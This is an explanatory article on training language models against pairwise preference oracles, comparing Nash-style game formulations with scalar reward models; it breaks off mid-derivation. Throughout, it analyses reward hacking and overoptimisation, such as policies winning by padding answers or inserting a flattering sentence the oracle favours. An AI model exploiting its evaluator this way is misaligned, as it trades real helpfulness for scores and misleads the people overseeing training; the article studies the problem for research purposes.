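# Exploitation of pairwise preference oracles in game-theoretic training of language models

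## How does training against a pairwise preference oracle work?

Game-theoretic preference training adjusts a language model so that people like its answers better. The model writes an answer to a prompt, an opponent (often a copy or an older version of the same model) writes another, and an automatic system called the preference oracle picks the better of the two. Training then makes winning answers more likely. The oracle replaces human raters, who could not keep up with the number of comparisons that training uses. But the oracle makes mistakes, and a model that trains against it for long enough can come to win because of them, which is called exploiting the oracle.

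### From human comparisons to a scalar reward

The method departs from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting language models to human preferences. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward, and rules that look sensible often have loopholes that let the program score highly while doing something nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring the objective from comparisons between behaviours.

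With a language model the work starts with people who look at a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and mark the one they prefer. The developers then train a scalar reward model on these choices. It is a network that takes the prompt and one response and outputs a single number, r(y; x), without seeing any rival response. To connect single scores with choices between pairs, the developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

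P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(y; x) − r(y′; x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y to y′. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.69 for y gives about 67%, and a lead of 2.2 gives about 90%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded human choices most probable.

The last stage is policy optimisation. A policy, in this vocabulary, is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and a language model is one. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, write the standard objective as

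maximise E[r(y; x)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that π_ref rarely gives. If π always gives the same answer, and π_ref gives that answer 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Subtracting this term is called KL regularisation, and a larger η makes the penalty weaker.

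The problem has an exact solution: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(η r(y; x)). The exponential magnifies small errors in the score. With η = 5, a response whose score is one point too high becomes about 148 times more likely, relative to other responses, than it should be.

### Replacing the score with a game

A single score per response also limits which preferences the model can represent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, labelled here A, B and C, and three kinds of rater. The first kind prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each kind is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs. If the three kinds are equally common, a random rater picks B over A two times in three, because a third of the raters prefer B and the rest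 choose at random. For the same reason, a random rater picks A over C and C over B two times in three. No set of scores can put B above A, A above C and C above B. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts even odds for every pair.

Game-theoretic training drops the scores and works with the preference function itself. P(y ≻ y′ | x) is a number between 0 and 1, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ as a response to x. It has to meet one condition, symmetry:

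P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x)

The game theory requires that swapping the two responses reverses the oracle's verdict and that a response compared with itself scores one half. The architecture of a network that reads the two texts one after the other does not guarantee either property.

From single responses the definition extends to whole policies. The expected win rate of π over π′, written P(π ≻ π′), is the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over prompts x, responses y drawn from π and responses y′ drawn from π′. That gives a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy and receives its win rate as payoff. The two payoffs always sum to one. The target of training is

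π* = arg max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

The formula's inner minimum finds the opponent against which each candidate π does worst, and the outer maximum selects the candidate with the best worst case. No worst case can be better than one half, because an opponent can copy the candidate. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that some policy reaches one half. This is the Nash equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time.

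In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always answers A would lose two-thirds of its comparisons to one that always answers B. If the first kind of rater shrinks to 30% of the population and the other two grow to 35% each, the equilibrium shifts slightly, to 35% A, 35% B and 30% C. A policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry score would answer A every time, and a small shift of the population in the other direction would make it answer B every time. Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture serves a divided population better. They also say that optimising preferences directly may avoid reward hacking.

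The game has a KL-regularised form too:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ)

where μ is the reference policy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Both players pay for their distance from μ, so the game stays symmetric, and Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one equilibrium. Their reason for the penalty concerns the oracle. A preference model is likely to be most accurate on responses like those in its training data, and the reference policy often produced that data.

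Other methods have no penalty in the game itself. The method in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) only keeps each new policy close to the previous one. This makes each step small, but many small steps can still take the policy far from where it started.

### One training step

In the simplest version, which Munos and colleagues use, a step begins with a random prompt. The current policy writes a response y, the opponent writes y′, and the oracle returns P(y ≻ y′ | x). The update moves the policy's parameters along

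∇ log π(y|x) · [ P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y|x) / μ(y|x)) ]

The first factor is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The bracket sets how far to move, and when it is negative, the update makes y less likely. Subtracting one half reduces the noise in the update without changing its average.

Suppose that the oracle gives y a probability of 0.8, so that the first two terms come to +0.3. Munos and colleagues chose τ = 0.008 after trying values from 0.005 to 0.02. If y is 20 times more likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy, the penalty is 0.008 × log 20, or 0.024, which hardly weakens the push towards y. To cancel the push, log(π/μ) would have to reach 37.5. The logarithm adds up over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response, so a 100-token response reaches 37.5 if each token is on average about 1.45 times more likely under the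 trained policy than under the reference policy.

Most self-play methods sample more than two responses to the same prompt from the current policy and compare each response with the others. The win-rate reward of a response is the share of its comparisons that it wins or, if the oracle returns probabilities, its average probability of winning.

Suppose an oracle compares all six pairs of four sampled answers, A to D (unrelated to the three above). It gives A a 0.7 chance of beating B, 0.6 of beating C and 0.2 of beating D. It gives B a 0.8 chance of beating C and 0.4 of beating D, and it gives C a 0.3 chance of beating D. By symmetry, the probability for each reversed pair is one minus the value given here.

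| Response | against A | against B | against C | against D | Win-rate reward | Reward with yes/no verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.3 | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | – | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | – | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the rewards if the oracle returns only a winner for each pair. A and B tie on average probability but receive different rewards here, because A wins two of its comparisons and a yes/no verdict discards the margin by which it loses to D.

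The rewards in both columns average one half, as they always do, because every win is another response's loss. A response's position within its group is therefore what matters. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training algorithm, subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With the probabilities as rewards, D gets +1.41, C gets −1.41, and A and B get zero, so the update makes D more likely and C less likely.

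Wu and colleagues instead use the same information to fit log(π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)) to η(w − 1/2), where w is the response's estimated win rate. If the average includes a response's tie with itself, D has a win rate of 0.65, so its log-probability should rise by 0.15η and C's should fall by the same amount.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with group size, since four responses make six pairs and eight make 28. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled groups of eight and found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a judge that graded each response alone.

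The methods differ mainly in where the opponent's responses come from and in how the win rate enters the update:

- Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, draws them from a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, which it makes by averaging the two models' log-probabilities token by token.
- Nash-EMA, from the same work, draws them from a model whose parameters are a running average of the current policy's past parameters.
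- SPO, which Swamy and colleagues proposed in 2024, plays the policy against itself and hands the win rate to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its experiments were on robotic and game tasks.
- SPPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, also plays the policy against itself, but in rounds: it samples a batch of responses, has the oracle compare them, and then fits the next policy to the win rates as described above.
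- Online training with an LLM judge, as Liu and colleagues do it, rewards each response with its win rate inside its own group, and a language model gives the verdicts.

Nash-MD's mixing weight, β, sets the opponent the policy trains against. At β = 0 the opponent is the current policy, which is plain self-play. At β = 1 it is the fixed reference policy, and training optimises for the best response to that one opponent, which need not be an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD approaches the regularised equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. The proof assumes a policy that stores a separate probability for every possible response, which real language models do not do.

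### Two kinds of oracle

The first kind of oracle is a learned preference model, a network trained on human comparisons that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that the first is preferred. It can be much smaller than the policy trained against it. Wu and colleagues used PairRM, which has about 0.4 billion parameters, to train a version of Mistral-7B, which has roughly 17 times as many. PairRM computes a relative score for each pair of responses and converts it to a probability with the logistic function σ. Because it scores pairs rather than individual responses, PairRM can represent cycles like the one among the three kinds of rater.

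Munos and colleagues built a larger preference model for summaries of Reddit posts. They started from T5X-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and prompted it to say which of two summaries was better. They read one of its output values as a probability and trained it on 92,820 human comparisons. At its best it agreed with the human choice in about 78% of test cases, compared with 76% for a scalar reward model of the same size. A version with 11 billion parameters did little better than the one with 3 billion.

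The second kind is an LLM judge, a language model that receives the comparison as a written instruction. Developers can use it as is or fine-tune it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-8B, one that gives its verdict immediately and one that writes out its reasoning first. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 79.8% to 90.0% for the first version and from 85.0% to 94.8% for the second.

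These percentages measure something different from the 78%, because the correct answers in this experiment came from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. It served as the gold judge, a stronger model that stands in for human preference so that researchers can check the training oracle whenever they want. Both kinds of figure are also limited because they describe the oracle's accuracy on a fixed set of responses, and training changes the responses.

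### Exploitation and exploitability

The mathematics above holds for any function that supplies P, which in practice is the oracle. If P were instead the true preference, the human preference probability that the oracle is meant to approximate, people would prefer the equilibrium policy to any alternative at least half the time.

Suppose that D, one of the four answers, is padded to twice the length of the others and that the oracle favours length. Human raters might pick D over A only 30% of the time, over B 40% and over C 50%. D's true win rate would then be 0.40, the lowest or close to the lowest in the group, but its reward from the oracle is 0.70, so the update makes D more likely. This is exploitation in a single training step. It doesn't require the model to have a plan, because padded answers can turn up by chance and win.

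As such steps accumulate, they can lead to overoptimisation, in which the policy scores better and better with the oracle while its true quality stalls or falls. Liu and colleagues observed this when the reward from the judge used in training rose while the reward from the gold judge fell. The win-rate reward can't be used to detect overoptimisation because its average within a group is fixed at one half. (Liu and colleagues give the average as zero, which is correct after normalisation.) They instead tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed outside model, GPT-4o.

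Game theorists have a similar word with a different meaning. The exploitability of a policy is the extent to which some opponent could beat it, and therefore a measure of its distance from equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues use the duality gap:

DualGap(π) = max over π₁ of P(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P(π ≻ π₂)

The first term is the win rate of the strongest opponent against π, and the second is the win rate of π against its strongest opponent. At an equilibrium both are one half and the gap is zero. The policy that always answers A in the three-rater example loses to B two times in three, so its gap is 2/3 − 1/3, or one third. Convergence proofs in this literature bound such quantities. Zhang and colleagues improve the bound on the gap for the average of the policies from T rounds of training, from one that shrinks like 1/√T to one that shrinks like 1/T. These proofs take the oracle as given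 and do not measure how far its preferences are from people's.

A policy can therefore have zero exploitability in the game and still exploit a flaw in the oracle. For example, an oracle might always prefer the response that contains a certain flattering sentence, and call a tie when both contain it. A policy that always includes the sentence wins or ties every comparison, so its duality gap is zero. The same is true of every other policy that always includes the sentence, however good or bad the rest of its responses are, so the game's payoffs don't distinguish the helpful policies from the useless ones.

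The two meanings of exploitation are easy to confuse in the papers. Munos and colleagues describe their self-play policy as vulnerable to exploitation by some of the Nash-MD policies, meaning that it loses to them. The strongest Nash-MD policy beat it in 59% of comparisons judged by the much larger PaLM 2 model. This result is about exploitability, and it does not show whether either policy was winning by exploiting errors in the preference model that trained it.

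## Which oracle errors does the Nash formulation remove, and which does it keep?

Munos and colleagues write in one sentence of their review of earlier work that optimising preferences directly has "the potential to avoid reward hacking". They give no argument for this there, and their experiments do not test it. They ran the experiments to show that the method works on a language model, and they say that their comparison with scalar-reward training does not establish which is better.

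The Nash formulation replaces the scalar score with a game, which stops the policy from exploiting form errors but not estimation errors. A scalar reward model makes a form error when no set of scores could match people's preferences. Any oracle, scalar or pairwise, makes an estimation error when it has learned those preferences badly, for instance because it was trained on too few comparisons or learned a bias toward long answers.

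### Errors of form

The cycle among three kinds of rater, which no scores can represent, is one form error. Another is that the fitted scores depend on which responses the raters compared. Munos and colleagues prove that when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitting it to unlimited comparisons of responses from a policy π gives scores that reproduce each response's average win rate against π exactly. The scores can still be wrong about individual pairs. Changing π changes the averages, and therefore the scores.

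*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) illustrates this with Condorcet's 1785 voting paradox. Three equally large groups of people rank three answers. One ranks them X > Y > Z, another Y > Z > X, and the last Z > X > Y. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds of the population prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X.

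Suppose raters see only the pairs X–Y and Y–Z. The fit then puts X 0.69 points above Y and Y 0.69 points above Z, which implies that people prefer X to Z 80% of the time, when the real figure is 33%. A policy that maximises these scores always answers X. If the data omit the X–Y pairs instead, the policy always answers Y, and if they omit the Y–Z pairs, it always answers Z.

Scores can mislead even without a cycle, as Munos and colleagues also note. Suppose 51% of people prefer X to Y, 51% prefer X to Z, and 99% prefer Y to Z. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, Y wins 74% of its comparisons and X only 51%, so Y gets the highest score even though a majority prefers X to Y. The equilibrium of the game is to answer X.

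A pairwise preference model can assign a separate value to every pair. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it learns the true preference for each pair the data cover, regardless of how often that pair appears. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers can reuse a preference model across training rounds and add data to it, whereas a scalar reward model needs refitting whenever the policy changes.

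Munos and colleagues caution that with limited data or an imperfect network, the preference model is only as good as the data near the pair being compared. Solving the game does not correct this estimation error. They also describe a variant in which people judge the responses live during training, which they say has the advantage of avoiding the bias of an approximate model. Pásztor and colleagues list the need for a well-specified and representative preference function as a limitation of both the Nash approach and their own.

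In the summarisation experiment, giving up the single score cut the oracle's disagreement with the human choices only from 24% to 22%. Part of the remaining 22% comes from inconsistency among the raters, which no model could predict, and the rest is the oracle's own error. This suggests that the single score caused only a small part of the disagreement, at least on this dataset.

### When scores fit, the game and the score agree

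If the oracle's verdicts do follow the Bradley–Terry model, the game without a KL penalty has the same solution as maximising the score. The proof is short. Let r be the oracle's scores and let y* be the response with the highest one. For every other response y′ the difference r(y*) − r(y′) is positive or zero, so

P(y* ≻ y′) = σ(r(y*) − r(y′)) ≥ 1/2

The policy that always answers y* has at least an even chance of winning against any opponent, because this holds for each response the opponent might give. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium policy. If y* is the only response with the top score, there is no other equilibrium. Any policy that sometimes answers something else loses to this one, since it ties when it answers y* and has less than an even chance when it doesn't.

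A scalar optimiser maximises the average of r(y) over the policy's responses. That average reaches its maximum, r(y*), only when the policy always answers y*, so the scalar optimiser arrives at the same policy as the Nash formulation.

The scores in this proof come from the oracle. The argument for the game doesn't need scores, because it uses only the fact that y* wins at least half the time against every rival. Social choice theorists call such a response a Condorcet winner. If the oracle wrongly makes a bad answer the Condorcet winner, that answer will be the game's equilibrium.

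The two methods can disagree when the policy is restricted in which distributions it can choose. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three responses, labelled here U, V and W, whose scores are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Without restrictions, both methods choose V. Now suppose the policy must give U exactly twice as often as V. The highest average score then comes from giving U two-thirds of the time and V one-third, which averages 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving W. But W beats that mixture in 50.5% of comparisons, so the game's solution is W.

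The difference arises because V's large score counts in full towards the average, whereas in a comparison no lead can be worth more than a guaranteed win. Munos and colleagues point out that a KL penalty can act as a soft restriction of this kind, so with the penalty the two objectives differ even when scores represent the preferences perfectly.

### What the KL penalty does when rewards have a ceiling

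At the equilibrium π* of the KL-regularised game, π* is the best reply to itself. Write w(y) = P(y ≻ π*) for the win rate of response y against π*, and keep τ for the strength of the penalty and μ for the reference policy. The opponent's own penalty is a constant from the player's point of view, so π* is the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) w(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / μ(y))

with the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

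w(y) − τ log(π(y) / μ(y)) − τ − λ = 0

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint and has the same value for every response. Solving for π(y) and absorbing the constants into the normalisation gives

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π*) / τ )

This is a fixed-point condition because π* appears on both sides. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) state the same condition in terms of logits (unnormalised log-probabilities), with the equilibrium logits equal to the reference policy's logits plus the win rate divided by the penalty strength. They identify the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often without always choosing the best one.

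For two responses, dividing one equation by the other gives

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [ μ(y) / μ(y′) ] · exp( (w(y) − w(y′)) / τ )

Two responses' win rates can differ by at most 1, so training cannot change the odds between them by more than a factor of e^(1/τ). With a scalar reward, the factor depends instead on r(y) − r(y′), which has no limit because scores can be any size.

The limit helps when the oracle greatly overrates one response. Suppose ordinary answers all tie with one another, but a fault in the oracle makes a garbled string beat any of them. The reference policy produces this string once in a million attempts. A scalar reward model with a similar fault might score the string 20 points too high. At τ = 0.2, that error multiplies the string's odds by e^100, and the policy produces nothing else. In the game, the string's win rate is exactly 0.5 higher than an ordinary answer's, however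 common the string has become. Its odds rise by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12, so the policy produces it about once in 80,000 attempts.

A smaller τ removes the protection. The table gives the largest possible change in the odds, the change for the garbled string, and the change from a much more ordinary mistake, in which the oracle gives an answer a 0.6 chance of beating its only rival when people would give it 0.4.

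| τ | Largest possible factor | Garbled string | Error from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 12 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 22,000 | 55 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10^21 | 72 billion | 22,000 |
| 0.008 | 2 × 10^54 | 10^27 | 72 billion |

The string becomes the policy's most common output once τ falls below about 0.036. At the 0.008 that Munos and colleagues chose, the ceiling hardly limits the policy. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token answer a one-in-three chance, it produces the whole answer about once in 5 × 10^47 attempts. Multiplying that probability by 2 × 10^54 is enough to make the answer the policy's usual reply.

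Pásztor and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and chose 0.001 because it gave the highest win rate over the starting model. They measured the win rate with the same preference function they trained on. Selecting a weight this way tends to favour weak penalties whether or not the answers get better.

The last column of the table is more worrying because an error from 0.4 to 0.6 keeps the win rate in the middle of its range, where the ceiling has no effect. At τ = 0.008, if the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the worse one becomes about 270,000 times more common than the better one. With a perfect oracle, the better answer would have the same advantage.

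Comparing the two methods at equal τ also favors the game. A 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.405 but a win-rate advantage of only 0.1, so for answers of similar quality, the game behaves like scalar training with a penalty about four times as strong. In practice, developers tune τ for each method. Munos and colleagues settled on 0.05 for their scalar baseline and 0.008 for the game. The game's τ was about six times smaller, which more than cancels the fourfold difference. If the reward model's scores were on the Bradley–Terry scale, a 60% preference shifted the log-odds by about 8 in the scalar run and by 12.5 in the game.

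*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes the strongest published case for a bounded reward. It studies reward models whose error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than an exponential decay would allow. It proves that some policies then obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even under a KL penalty.

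If a response is overscored by 1,000 points and the reference policy gives it once in a million attempts, raising its frequency to 1% adds 10 points to the average score but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. The other 99% of answers stay the same. In the game, the same change raises the win rate by at most 0.01. Because win rates are bounded between 0 and 1, this failure can't occur in the form Kwa and colleagues describe.

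The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors. They prove that with such errors, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. They were worried about future reward sources.

Scalar training can also limit the reward without using a game. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that lowering a cap on the reward during training reduced reward hacking in much the same way as raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the training reward and improved the win rate. The best results came from S-shaped functions centred on the reference model's level, which rise quickly at first and then flatten.

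Under a Bradley–Terry oracle, the win rate is also an S-shaped function of the score, but the curve is centred on the opponent's score. In self-play the opponent improves along with the policy, so the curve shifts and a small lead over the opponent keeps earning reward. With a fixed cap, further improvement earns no extra reward once the policy reaches the cap.

A win rate limits how much one answer can hurt a policy's score, as well as how much it can help. Horwitz and colleagues object that averaging win rates doesn't distinguish a policy that occasionally produces something catastrophic from one that never does, if both win equally often. If one answer in a hundred is dangerous, the policy's win rate falls by at most one percentage point, however dangerous the answer is. A scalar score could in principle reflect the severity, if the reward model had learned it.

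Some methods remove the ceiling on purpose. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) regard the regularised equilibrium as a distortion of true human preferences. Their algorithm repeatedly solves the regularised game and makes the solution the new reference policy, and they prove that this converges to the equilibrium of the unregularised game. Each stage can move the odds by up to a factor of e^(1/τ), so k stages can move them by up to e^(k/τ), and the ceiling disappears as k grows. This is sound if the oracle is accurate, but if it isn't, removing the penalty also removes a limit on how far the policy can follow the oracle's mistakes.

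For scalar rewards, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k runs with penalty strength τ, each starting from a reset reference, have exactly the same optimum as a single run with strength τ/k. In the paper's experiment, however, training with resets reached a similar reward-model score but a significantly higher true reward than single-stage training. How much a real training run exploits its oracle therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on the optimum.

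### Two faulty oracles, worked through

In this example, people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time and to answer C 90% of the time. Scores of 2.20 for A, 1.79 for B and 0 for C reproduce both figures and imply that people prefer B to C 86% of the time. There is no form error to remove, because a scalar reward model could represent these preferences exactly. With a perfect oracle, both methods would always answer A. The table compares two faulty oracles with the true preferences.

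| Comparison | True preference | Oracle 1 | Oracle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A over C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B over C | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Oracle 1 reverses the A–B preference and is otherwise nearly right. It has B beating A 60% of the time, but the true rate is 40%. It also has B beating C 90% of the time, so B is the Condorcet winner under this oracle and the equilibrium is always to answer B. A Bradley–Terry fit to Oracle 1's verdicts, with all pairs equally common, also ranks B first, so a scalar optimiser makes the same mistake.

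A strong enough KL penalty softens the result. With τ = 0.2 and a reference policy that gives each answer a third of the time, the fixed-point solution is about 58% B, about 36% A and the rest C. With τ = 0.008, the policy almost always answers B.

Oracle 2 has the A–B pair right, but it puts C ahead of A. Now A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. No answer beats both of the others, and by symmetry the equilibrium gives each a third of the time. Against a policy that always answers A, the equilibrium truly wins

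(0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 1/3

of its comparisons. It gives C a third of the time although nine people in ten prefer A to C, and it does worse than the policy trained on Oracle 1, which at least wins 40%.

The penalty makes no difference here if the reference policy is uniform. All three answers have a win rate of one half against the equilibrium, so the exponential factor in the fixed-point equation is the same for each at any τ.

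A scalar reward model fitted to Oracle 2 on equal numbers of each pair gives all three answers the same score. A slight imbalance in the data then tips the choice to one of them, and the resulting policy wins 50%, 40% or 10% of its comparisons with A, depending on the answer. These rates also average one third. The mixed equilibrium gives that average in every training run, while the result of scalar training depends on which answer is chosen. The equilibrium therefore reduces the risk of the worst outcome, but it doesn't recover the information that the oracle got wrong.

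According to the oracle, its equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. If the oracle is off by at most ε on every pair, the policy's true win rate is therefore at least 1/2 − ε. Oracle 1 is off by at most 0.2, which guarantees 30%, and its policy actually gets 40%. Oracle 2 is off by 0.5 on the A–C pair, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Scalar optimisation has the same type of guarantee. If every score is within ε of the truth, the chosen response is at most 2ε worse than the best. Both guarantees require the oracle to be accurate on the responses the trained policy gives, some of which may be unlike anything in the data.

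### Real cycles and diverse answers

Defenders of the Nash formulation can reply that Oracle 2 might be right. Some populations do have cyclic preferences, and for them the mixture gives different people a chance of seeing the answer they like, a chance most of them would not get with a scalar optimiser.

How closely an equilibrium reflects a divided population depends on how the population is divided. Suppose the three groups in Condorcet's paradox differ in size, with 40% of people ranking the answers X, Y, Z, 35% ranking them Y, Z, X and 25% ranking them Z, X, Y. The formula that Pásztor and colleagues give for this game puts the equilibrium at 50% X, 20% Y and 30% Z. Z appears more often than Y, although fewer people rank it first, because the equilibrium depends on the margins between pairs of answers and need not follow how many people favour each.

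If the first group grows to 51%, X beats both rivals and the equilibrium is to always answer X. The other 49% then get no representation in the output. An equilibrium is certain to be mixed only when no answer has majority support against every other answer. Pásztor and colleagues add that randomness can be a drawback in applications where people need consistent answers.

They also report an experiment in which the game did keep more variety. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a separate reward model for each attribute and treated the five models as voters. They counted low verbosity and low complexity as good.

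Scalar training with the RLOO algorithm collapsed, and the model kept giving the same short, simple apology for being unable to discuss political topics. According to the reward models, this reply beat the starting model 85% of the time on verbosity and 89% on complexity, but only 32% on helpfulness. Nash-MD won more than 60% of comparisons on every attribute and averaged 73%, compared with 59% for RLOO. When each model could draw five samples and submit the best one, RLOO's average fell to 34%, while Nash-MD's was 72%.

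Part of the explanation is how the two methods combine the attributes. According to Pásztor and colleagues, RLOO maximised the average of the five scores, and verbosity and complexity yielded the highest values. In the game, each attribute has one vote, however large the margin. The experiment is therefore evidence that limiting each attribute's influence can prevent a crude form of reward hacking.

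It is weaker evidence for the equilibrium itself. All the win rates come from the reward models used in training. Both methods used τ = 0.001, which is effectively a much weaker penalty when the objective is an unbounded score than when it is a win rate. Nash-MD also favoured the same two attributes, with 86% on verbosity, an emphasis that Pásztor and colleagues consider suboptimal.

Constructing a cycle in human preferences is easier than measuring how often cycles occur. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, write that preferences often show non-transitive patterns, and Wang and colleagues call such preferences prevalent across diverse populations. Munos and colleagues are more cautious, describing whether individuals have cyclic preferences as a subject of long-standing research. They base their argument on groups, whose combined preferences can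 be cyclic even when each member's are consistent.

Pásztor and colleagues counted the cycles in the preference function that they built from the five reward models. For each prompt they collected 20 answers, five from each of four models, and recorded which answer won in every pair. The comparisons contained at least one cycle for 57% of the prompts, whereas practically every prompt would have had one if coin flips had decided the pairs. About a third of the prompts had between one and nine cycles, and only 2.5% had a thousand or more.

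This count measures cycles in a model of human preferences, and the model is not very accurate. On held-out data, the reward models for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity picked the better answer 59% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The verbosity model was right 78% of the time. Some of the cycles must reflect real trade-offs, such as one between a brief answer and a complete one. Others probably come from the model's mistakes, and we can't tell from the count how many are of each kind.

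LLM judges also produce cycles, and the evidence about the cause is better in their case. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports cycles in the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, in all four scenarios it examines. Cycles generally became more common as the compared models got closer in quality. The older and weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo had higher rates throughout. The proposed explanation is that it could not tell good answers from bad ones and relied on its biases instead.

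*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise finds fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier researchers tried rewording the instructions with six prompt templates and achieved only limited improvement.

These cycles become rarer as the judge improves, which suggests that most of them are estimation errors, since a better judge should reproduce cycles in real human preferences at least as faithfully as a worse one. Self-play also makes such errors likely, because the judge compares answers from the same policy, or from a policy and a recent version of it, and these tend to be close in quality. When a cycle arises from such errors, the equilibrium spreads its probability over both good and bad answers, as it does with Oracle 2.

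The algorithm uses only the matrix of win rates, which is the same whether a preference cycle comes from a judge's mistakes or from real disagreement. Distinguishing the two would require human verdicts on the same responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences, so it treats transitivity as the sign of a more capable judge.

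## Do learned preference models get overoptimised like scalar reward models?

Learned preference models probably get overoptimised too, because the Nash formulation does not remove the oracle's estimation errors, but researchers have measured this far less thoroughly for pairwise models than for scalar ones. For scalar reward models, experiments show how far a policy can move before its true quality starts to fall, and how that distance depends on the reward model's size and the amount of training data. The closest comparison of the two kinds of oracle covers only two tasks, and its results depend partly on the instructions given to the evaluating judge.

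### The scalar baseline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for later experiments. Human labels cost too much to check a policy at every stage of training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored those policies with the gold model.

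They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays the same but writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Both ways, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues measured the distance as d = √KL(π ‖ π_init), where π_init is the policy before optimisation, and found that two formulas described the gold score R well:

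best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is zero at the start. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score climbs, and β sets how fast the gains diminish. Both vary with the proxy and between the two optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several, but the best-of-n formula, chosen using results for n up to 1,000, then predicted new results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

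The peak of the reinforcement learning curve follows from setting the derivative to zero:

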